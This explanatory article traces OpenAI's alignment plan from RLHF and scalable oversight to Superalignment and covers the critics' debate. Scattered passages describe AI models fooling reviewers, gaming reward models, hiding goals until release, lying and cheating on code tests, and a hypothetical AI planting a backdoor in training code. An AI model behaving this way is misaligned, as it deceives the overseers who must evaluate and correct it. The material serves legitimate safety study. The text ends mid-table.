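# OpenAI's alignment research plan, from the three-part approach of 2022 to Superalignment

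## How AI models are supervised, and why OpenAI expected supervision to fail

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published a plan for aligning advanced AI in August 2022. Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what its developers and users intend, even where they cannot check what it does. The plan had three parts: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research. In July 2023 the company recast the plan as Superalignment, a four-year program with its own team, and ten months later it dissolved the team. The plan was based on a training method that worked, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and on a forecast that RLHF would stop working once models took on tasks whose results people could not judge.

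### Learning from comparisons

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The model can then write by drawing one token after another from its predicted probabilities. This produces a likely continuation, but not always a useful one. On the web, for example, a question is often followed by more questions, so the model may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts the pretrained model to a task, usually with examples of the task done well.

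Somebody has to produce those examples, though, and for many tasks people can recognize a good result without being able to produce one. Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The result of a board game can serve as the reward, but a summary has no built-in score, so RLHF learns the reward from people.

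Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with modern neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score, r₁ and r₂, and turns the scores into a probability:

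P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. Chess ratings convert the gap between two players into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to raise its predicted score, people compare clips of the new behavior, and the process repeats. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

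Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the loop over to text. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters in the version they used, write four continuations of each prompt, and asked labelers to choose the best. Their reward model was the same language model with a new last layer that puts out a single number. For a prompt x and an output y, the model in training then received the reward

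R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π the model in training and ρ the model it started from. The subtracted term penalizes the new model for making an output much more likely than the original model did, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. With 5,000 comparisons as training data, the tuned model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original's 86% of the time. By 2022 the same method, used in a line of models called InstructGPT, was OpenAI's main technique for aligning the language models it sold.

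### What happens when the reviewer cannot see the flaw

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to optimize for human judgment, its only source of information about what is good. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), because RLHF assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the models do. It gave finding all the flaws in a large codebase as an example of a task where they cannot.

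Suppose a model writes two versions of a long program and a reviewer has to choose between them. One version contains a security hole that the reviewer could not find in a week, but it has tidy comments and passes every test the reviewer thinks to run, so the reviewer picks it. The reward model learns to give high scores to tidy comments and passed tests, but learns nothing about the hole, because no reviewer's choice depended on it. Reinforcement learning then makes programs of this kind more common. Nobody notices the problem, since the reward is rising and the reviewers are satisfied. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training rewards programs that look right to reviewers.

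A small version of this had already appeared in the 2017 experiments. A robot hand that had to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth. They could do so because they knew what a real grasp looks like and could see that the hand wasn't grasping the object. Nobody can recognize a failure this way in a program too large for anyone to understand.

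The text experiments are harder to interpret. After 60,000 comparisons, the summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a crude baseline that copies the first three sentences. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy, with no mention of copying, and some may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The models may therefore have learned to satisfy this shortcut rather than to summarize, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that asking the same labelers to grade the finished model could not settle the question. The labels also lacked a firm standard. When given four samples, the researchers agreed among themselves on the best one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

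RLHF has another well-known weakness, which, unlike this one, more feedback can fix. A reward model only approximates the judgment of the people it learned from, so a system under training can find outputs that score well but that any person would reject. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces a case from an Atari game in which researchers had frozen the reward model, and the predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. New comparisons help here because people see the bad behavior and mark it down. They don't help with the codebase, because the same reviewer would repeat the same mistake.

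In 2022, OpenAI did not think the limit was close. It thought people were still "pretty good" at evaluating its models' work, but it saw RLHF as a building block that would not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment research, was blunter a year later in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said RLHF would not scale because it relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing, and no one could look through the output of what might amount to millions of virtual researchers.

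### Three proposals for a stronger judge

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed three ways of using AI to help people judge AI's work. Researchers now group these under scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot evaluate well unaided. The proposals draw on an idea from computer science, that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

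*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge assesses only the point where the exchange ends, rather than everything relevant to the choice. In the codebase example, a debater would win by showing the judge the line with the hole.

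Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie to the judge than to refute a lie. In theory, if the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters play perfectly, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a single proposed answer reaches only NP, a class that PSPACE contains. The one formal experiment used an image classifier as judge. It saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, which an honest debater and a lying one revealed in turn, and it sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. When it classified digits from six random pixels, its accuracy was 59.4%. People may be worse judges than that. Irving and colleagues raised the problem of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and they doubted that a person could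 follow a debate over unfamiliar concepts. A judge who cannot follow the debate does no harm if the debaters admit that the question is too hard, but does a great deal of harm if one of them gets away with a lie. The titles of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) indicate that researchers were still working on this problem eight years later.

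In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and split each of those again. The model is then trained to reproduce the combined answers, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model, gradually widening the range of questions it can answer. This assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% gain would be enough, but the person has to think of the right subquestions, and could miss a security hole that arises only from the interaction of two distant parts of a program. In debate, an opponent has a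 reason to look for such flaws. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hard-coded algorithm instead of a person to split the questions. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers, and needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting instead of tens of millions of solved problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these results gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

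Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind, stays closest to ordinary RLHF. People still give feedback and a reward model still learns from it, but models from one round help people evaluate the models of the next. When a model is learning to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take people far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each assistant has learned its smaller task through reward modeling too. Leike and colleagues also imagined a model that runs experiments and writes research papers while another helps people review them. They assumed that a reward model can learn what users intend, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where judging the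 answer is as hard as giving it, but it usually holds if the model must also explain its answer. People must also make sure the assistants cover every aspect of the work, because the new model's behavior can be arbitrary in any aspect that nobody checks. If errors stay bounded, trust can pass from one round to the next as in a proof by induction, but the proposal left open whether they do. If errors compound, the last model may be badly wrong even though every evaluator is satisfied. Leike and colleagues cautioned against treating the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Four years later OpenAI named recursive reward modeling as the main basis of its work on AI-assisted evaluation.

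### The alignment team before the plan

A small group wrote most of this work. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI, helped write the 2017 paper on preferences, the papers on debate and amplification, and the 2019 paper on language models. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the 2017 work, with Leike on the DeepMind side. Christiano later led OpenAI's language model alignment team.

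Most of the group then left. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* listed others who had left, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Tom Brown, a co-author of both the 2017 and 2019 papers. The new project was Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. The Decoder attributes the split to objections to OpenAI's more commercial direction after Microsoft became involved in 2019, though OpenAI mentioned no disagreement in its announcement. Christiano left at about the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When one commenter in the thread wondered what alignment research OpenAI still had, another replied that Leike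 had recently joined and would lead the team.

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a short biography from a training program for alignment researchers, credits him with developing OpenAI's approach to alignment research. He signed the August 2022 plan with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the 2019 experiments with GPT-2.

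## The August 2022 plan, its argument and its early critics

Leike, Schulman and Wu published the plan on August 24, 2022. Its first two parts, human feedback and AI-assisted evaluation, continued work the company was already doing. That work was meant to lead to the third part, in which OpenAI would build a system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. OpenAI thought it could probably build such a system without any fundamentally new ideas about alignment. The post covered only the technical problem, not the question of whose wishes AI should follow.

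### The argument for automating alignment research

Leike had proposed the idea in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an essay he shared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He reasoned that people might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, but such a system could help them reach one. Alignment research also had more ideas than people to pursue them, so automating it would let a laboratory make more progress by adding computing power. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) still used the abbreviation "alignment MVP".

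The argument in the August plan has five premises:

1. Nobody knows a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI becomes, and finding one is probably very difficult.
2. People do not have to find it themselves. They need a system that makes progress on alignment faster and better than they do, and that can then help align its successors.
3. Evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance, so people can review the system's work.
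4. The system needs human-level ability only in the fields that alignment research draws on. This should make it easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people.
5. Language models suit the task. They have learned a lot about human values from the internet, they do not pursue goals of their own by default, and much alignment research consists of writing text or code.

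OpenAI concluded that it should aim to hand almost all the intellectual work of alignment research to AI and have people focus on reviewing the results. Its models were not capable enough for this in 2022, and it did not know when they would be.

The plan's argument depends mostly on its claim about evaluation. If people can judge alignment research, perhaps with other models pointing out flaws, then OpenAI already had the training methods it needed and only had to improve them. If they can't, training will produce research that only looks right, like the tidy program with a security hole.

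Leike defended the plan that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A few years earlier, he wrote, the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch in games, with goals such as surviving and winning. Developers would have had to teach them what people value, starting with what a human society is. Language models already learn about these things from their training text. Leike also listed things that an automated researcher could do without, including internet access, a lasting memory and goals that span long periods. Developers could even remove knowledge it did not need, as a precaution. It could also be expensive to align. This extra cost, called the alignment tax, can price a product out of the market if it is high, but a system used only inside the laboratory does not have to compete with other products.

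However, he thought the narrow system needed closer watching than others in one respect, because its research would shape the next generation of AI and a misaligned system could use that research to gain power over people.

The view that language models have no goals of their own fit the models of 2022 better than later ones. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike noted that reinforcement learning had since become a much larger part of training. Early models trained heavily this way showed worrying behavior. For example, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests that checked its code. Even so, he thought alignment looked increasingly solvable.

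### What OpenAI conceded

One of the five limitations OpenAI listed at the end of the plan could defeat its whole argument. The least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if not properly aligned. OpenAI would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before models could help with it.

AI assistants might also amplify small errors. If a model that helps people review code tends to miss one kind of bug, the models trained on those reviews learn that such bugs aren't penalized, and they may pass this on to other models when they become assistants themselves. OpenAI expected the transition from current models to AGI to be fairly continuous, but it acknowledged that a sudden jump or a new kind of AI could make most of the lessons from InstructGPT useless. The whole plan was about producing a good training signal. OpenAI acknowledged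 that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with that signal, but argued that AGI would need a good one anyway.

The remaining limitation was that the plan gave too little weight to robustness, which means keeping a model's behavior reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. OpenAI said it was underinvested in both and invited researchers to apply. Interpretability matters more to the argument because it offers a way to check a model without judging its output.

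### The challenge from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, had worked on alignment for many years and had become very pessimistic about it. On December 1, 2022, Rob Bensinger relayed the views of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they described as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but strongly supported its decision to publish the plan. A written plan forces an organization to put its main assumptions in one place, where others can look for inconsistencies. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, and he and Soares challenged both companies to publish one. They also asked readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any. When a commenter asked what MIRI's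 plan was, Bensinger replied that MIRI did not have one either and was trying to fund any neglected idea with even a "tiny scrap of hope".

Vojta Kovarik, an AI researcher, responded to the challenge with a numbered list of objections. He called the plan a "meta-plan" because, as he saw it, OpenAI did not know how to solve alignment and so would first build an AI that makes people smarter, then try again. He also addressed the admission about interpretability and robustness. If these fields matter, he argued, some step of the plan should fail without them, but he could not find that step. He compared this to a mathematical proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which is a bad sign. Other readers were more favorable. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that too few people were working seriously on the problem, but thought OpenAI's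 approach was probably the closest thing to a plausible plan.

Kovarik's most practical request was that OpenAI publish predictions, check them to find out whether the plan was failing, and have a procedure for changing course. OpenAI had stated several assumptions, such as a fairly continuous path to AGI, but had not explained how it would notice if one of them was false.

Leike thanked the critics in the same thread and linked to his December essay, which he did not expect to persuade most of them. The essay has a partial answer to Kovarik. Leike argued that research becomes much easier with a system that works at least a little and a metric that shows whether a change has improved it. OpenAI had such metrics for smaller problems, like how often people preferred a model's answers or how much effort testers needed to make the model misbehave. It had none yet for aligning AGI, and Leike expected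 models to eventually learn to fool the people who judged their answers. He also insisted that developers always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned before relying on it, but he did not specify what would count as showing this.

In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023), Jeffrey Ladish worried most that OpenAI might fix nearly all the visible problems in its language models within a few years, declare success, and scale up a system that only appeared to be aligned. He thought that none of the metrics Leike mentioned would reveal this, but that the right interpretability tools could. He would have felt much better about the plan if OpenAI had committed its future research assistants to building those tools.

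### Whether people can judge alignment research

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had attacked the claim about evaluation in the discussion of the March essay. He argued that a search for research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Another commenter illustrated the problem with hypothetical numbers. If a reviewer would find 2²⁰⁰ possible texts promising as alignment proposals, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a system that picks at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of success, which is effectively zero. Selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising would not help, because all the candidates already do. The system would need some other way to favor proposals that work.

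Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that the same counting argument would also rule out progress by human researchers. Almost everything a person could write that would look like good alignment work is also wrong, yet people make progress. Wentworth answered that people can observe their own reasoning and trust the process as well as the result, whereas an AI might find it easier to fake a line of thought that people can follow than to actually think that way. Christiano agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. But he expected good work to quickly become easier if the review was long and the critics were about as well informed as the author. He also did not accept an argument in which the reviewer's skill made no difference until it was nearly perfect. Both agreed that their disagreement depended on this point.

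Leike narrowed the claim in his reply in the thread. He thought the strong form, that people can reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals without help, was probably false. If it were true, ordinary RLHF would be sufficient. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker form, that with AI assistance, people are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Reviewers could also reject some good proposals, since more computing power would produce others, as long as they accepted hardly any bad ones. The whole plan therefore depends on assisted evaluation, which OpenAI had tried only on tasks such as summarizing text.

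The December essay supports the general principle with examples from many fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the organizers had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike called this incredibly high and compared it favorably with the 70–80% agreement between OpenAI's labelers.

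The NeurIPS agreement figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of papers. By comparison, two labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right, and Leike granted that the NeurIPS results did not settle the matter for alignment research.

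He also gave several counterexamples. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in them, so the market is full of poor ones. The most relevant example is a malicious AI that writes training code. It could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the trained model misbehave, just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Reviewers would also have to inspect suspicious code without running it, and might find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch. Leike therefore conceded that evaluation might not be easier than generation in the situation Wentworth had in mind, where the author of the research is trying to deceive the reviewer.

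Leike also argued more generally that if nobody can recognize a good solution to alignment, human research is in trouble too, because whoever finds the solution cannot convince anyone else to use it. One reply in the March thread was that people make honest mistakes, which nobody has selected for looking correct. Another commenter feared that people would instead be convinced too easily. He pointed to cryptography, where researchers had learned to distrust arguments that merely look good. Christiano answered that recognizing a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. The commenter then estimated that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good cipher has to withstand. On this view, most of the work is learning how to evaluate solutions, and alignment researchers have barely begun it. Christiano considered this a reason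 for people to keep doing alignment research, since they need to understand a subject well to train AI to work on it.

Some knowledge might be impossible to check even with a capable assistant. Suppose a model is extremely good at predicting how molecules affect the body but cannot explain its predictions. It designs a drug, and nobody can tell from the design whether the drug is safe. Clinical trials would miss side effects that take decades to appear. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a model to reveal such knowledge. Leike answered that the assistant can point out the missing evidence, and people then discard the work. This protects them from a deceptive model but also means discarding good work from an honest one. He thought alignment research could tolerate this loss, and early tests at OpenAI had found only a small gap between the flaws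 a model could detect and the flaws it would describe when asked. But it worried him that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

Leike made his clearest concession about philosophy. In the discussion of the December essay, *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* (2022), Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, asked how OpenAI meant to automate the philosophical parts of the problem, such as what it means to help people whose own goals are confused. Leike was less optimistic about these parts. He was not sure that philosophy is always easier to evaluate than to produce, and he could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was wrong but very hard to refute. He hoped that only a few philosophical problems would have to be solved in time. Wei Dai pointed out that even a few could be a serious obstacle, and that the worst case was work that seemed to succeed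 because its readers had fallen for a bad argument.

In 2025, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summed up Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's concerns as "garbage-in, garbage-out". In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues extended the objection to AI systems that do research without trying to deceive anyone.

### Whether a useful system would be safe

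Yudkowsky expected that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would also be smart enough to be trying to kill people. Leike understood the view at MIRI to be that good alignment research requires consequentialist reasoning (the ability to model the world and search for actions that lead to a goal), and that a system with this ability will find ways to gain power. Christiano wrote in the March thread that Yudkowsky had never really explained why AI's help must come too late, though he himself put the chance that AI would improve itself at a critical pace before it made progress on alignment at roughly 50%.

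Leike answered with the example of a theorem prover, which takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or counterexample that a simple program can check. It would speed up any alignment research that relies on formal mathematics, without needing knowledge of the world or goals in it. The example is a good answer to the claim that every useful system is dangerous, but it does not show that a safe system could do most of alignment research, which the plan requires.

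In the discussion of the December essay, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished between doing alignment research and assisting it. Google Docs assists his research, he wrote, and nobody worries about its motives. He favored tools that make researchers 20% more productive, if that was OpenAI's aim, but thought this hardly amounted to a plan for solving alignment. Leike expected much more, writing that a laboratory could turn extra computing power directly into alignment research. Byrnes thought that a system capable of this would need consequentialist reasoning and would arrive too late to plan around. Leike replied that it was an open question how much of this reasoning was necessary for 95% or 99% of the work. A system that learns to prove one theorem at a time may plan well within each proof without pursuing any goal beyond it. He expected a lot to depend on how long a stretch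 of activity each round of training rewards.

Wentworth's essay *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) objects to the basic idea of having AI supervise AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who compared using unreliable software to correct unreliable hardware to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Eli Lifland, a researcher and forecaster, replied in *Utilizing AI for alignment* that this was already happening, since every Google search by an alignment researcher runs on a language model. But a search engine only assists the researcher, and Wentworth explained in a comment that he mainly objected to relying on one AI to save people from another. He accepted that the strategy might have a decent chance with good enough interpretability tools, though interpretability was one of two fields in which OpenAI admitted in its August plan that it was underinvesting.

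Those tools matter because training sees only what a model does. A reader who took up Bensinger's challenge put the problem in terms of probability. Observing good behavior changes the odds that a model is aligned according to Bayes' rule:

P(aligned | behaves well) / P(misaligned | behaves well) = [P(behaves well | aligned) / P(behaves well | misaligned)] × [P(aligned) / P(misaligned)]

An intelligent model with other goals will behave well if it knows that people will release it only if it does. The first ratio on the right is then close to 1, so the evidence barely changes the odds. This argument applies only to models that understand their situation and can plan around it. The reader suspected that OpenAI was counting on language models becoming useful research assistants long before they could do that.

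Leike's work was mostly on outer alignment, which means getting the training objective right. The reader's worry is about inner alignment, or whether the model adopts that objective. Leike noted that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated an inner alignment failure arising in a language model. He proposed to keep supervising models after their release, so that people could notice when one began to pursue the wrong goal and retrain it. This requires reliable evaluation, a way to detect that conditions have changed, and a guarantee that the model does nothing irreversible before people correct it. The approach suits a model that picked up a slightly wrong goal and shows it in new situations, but it would miss a model that hides its goal until nobody can retrain it. In his reply to Byrnes, Leike acknowledged that it matters whether a model's motives come from the reward model, which people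 can test, or from something opaque inside the model.

He did not treat the good results of 2022 as proof that stronger models could be aligned. He wrote that researchers should not expect to align strong models if they could not align weak ones, but that success on "easy mode" did not guarantee success on hard mode. Years later, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he still described the field as being on easy mode because models were not yet really superhuman.

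### Faster alignment or faster AI

Leike himself had raised another difficulty in March 2022, that a system that automates alignment research can also automate work on making AI more capable. Alignment researchers, like everyone else in machine learning, spend most of their day looking at data, writing code and training models. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) to argue against the hope that a narrow system would be enough.

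Leike answered in December that machine learning researchers would automate their work as soon as they could, whether or not the safety team took part. He also argued that alignment research had more basic questions left to settle, so AI could help it more. Finally, he said progress in AI had come more from computing power than from research. The computing power used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, growing about 26-fold in the 16 months it took efficiency to double. He gave this last argument little weight, because the trend might end or someone might discover a much better design for AI models.

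Ladish found the first answer confusing. He agreed that safety researchers should use capable research assistants if they already exist, but in his view this did not explain why OpenAI should build them or why the acceleration is acceptable. He thought an unaligned AGI was far easier to build than an aligned one, so if a tool helped both projects equally, the dangerous one would be finished first. A commenter on the December essay asked why OpenAI's safety staff did not work on interpretability while other researchers automated machine learning, if those researchers were going to do so anyway.

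Soares had two further reasons to expect alignment to fall behind. Ladish cites him for the point that some necessary parts of alignment research may take a long time no matter how many researchers, human or artificial, work on them. Christiano worried similarly about work that can't start until earlier work is complete, and he recommended putting about as much effort into preparing to automate the research as into doing it directly. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares added that people have to understand an AI better to aim it, and that this understanding also lets them make it more capable. He guessed that the big gains in capability would come first, which would keep alignment in "catch-up mode" even if the alignment research was good.

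Leike's strongest answer was about resources inside a company. In 2022, alignment research was short of talented people, and a laboratory cannot quickly turn capabilities researchers into alignment researchers. Once AI did the research, the laboratory could move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its safety methods proved inadequate. He added that asking for more resources is much easier than asking colleagues to stop a project they are excited about. This is plausible as a description of how colleagues behave, but the safety team would still need the company to grant its requests, and OpenAI had not committed any particular share of its computing power to alignment in the August plan.

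## Training on human feedback, the plan's first part

Training on human feedback was the only part of the plan that OpenAI was already using in a product it sold. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published in March 2022, five months before the plan, described how the company trained InstructGPT. All three people who signed the plan also co-wrote the paper.

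### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict web text, in versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, supplied the feedback. Most prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, whose requests included story ideas and summaries.

Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also had to write most of the prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom gave it plain instructions.

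Next, for about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this yields far more comparisons than prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from each pair by minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability, as in the 2017 experiments. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

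Finally, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them without human judgment, and reinforcement learning trained the model to score higher. The researchers subtracted from each score the same penalty for drifting as in the GPT-2 experiments, β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], where ρ is now the model trained on the demonstrations.

This last stage made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reduced this loss, called an alignment tax, by mixing in some of the original training on web text. Increasing the penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the test results.

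This training required relatively little compute and human labor. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. For the largest model, training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining compute. OpenAI estimated the human effort at about 20,000 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work for each of 40 people.

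### What the raters preferred, and what went wrong

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Part of the gap arose because nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. But InstructGPT also invented information about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks like summarization, where the answer should contain only what is in the source.

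Over 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. This mattered more for the plan than for the product, because people have less to check if models extend what they learn from feedback to tasks that nobody supervised. However, Ouyang and colleagues only collected examples of this and did not measure how often it happened.

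The researchers also reported that InstructGPT made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model gave several theories about the benefits. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately. They suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly in general.

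Harmful requests were a more serious problem. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it produced much more. The training had rewarded obedience, because the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared answers, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Some customers also found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models, a difference OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks.

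The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons OpenAI paid only one of them to judge. Ouyang and colleagues had aligned the model with the preferences of a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. They did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

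The hedging answers are a mild case of a model scoring well on what the reward model has learned but not on what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this problem grows as training pushes the score higher. Using human raters would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead. They defined its score, the gold reward, as true quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

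They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged: it writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of the log ratio in the penalty above, or how much more likely the new procedure makes its own answers than the original model did. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

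Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the original model. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β makes the proxy's errors undo the gain sooner.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are round numbers for illustration, not values from the experiments.

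| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
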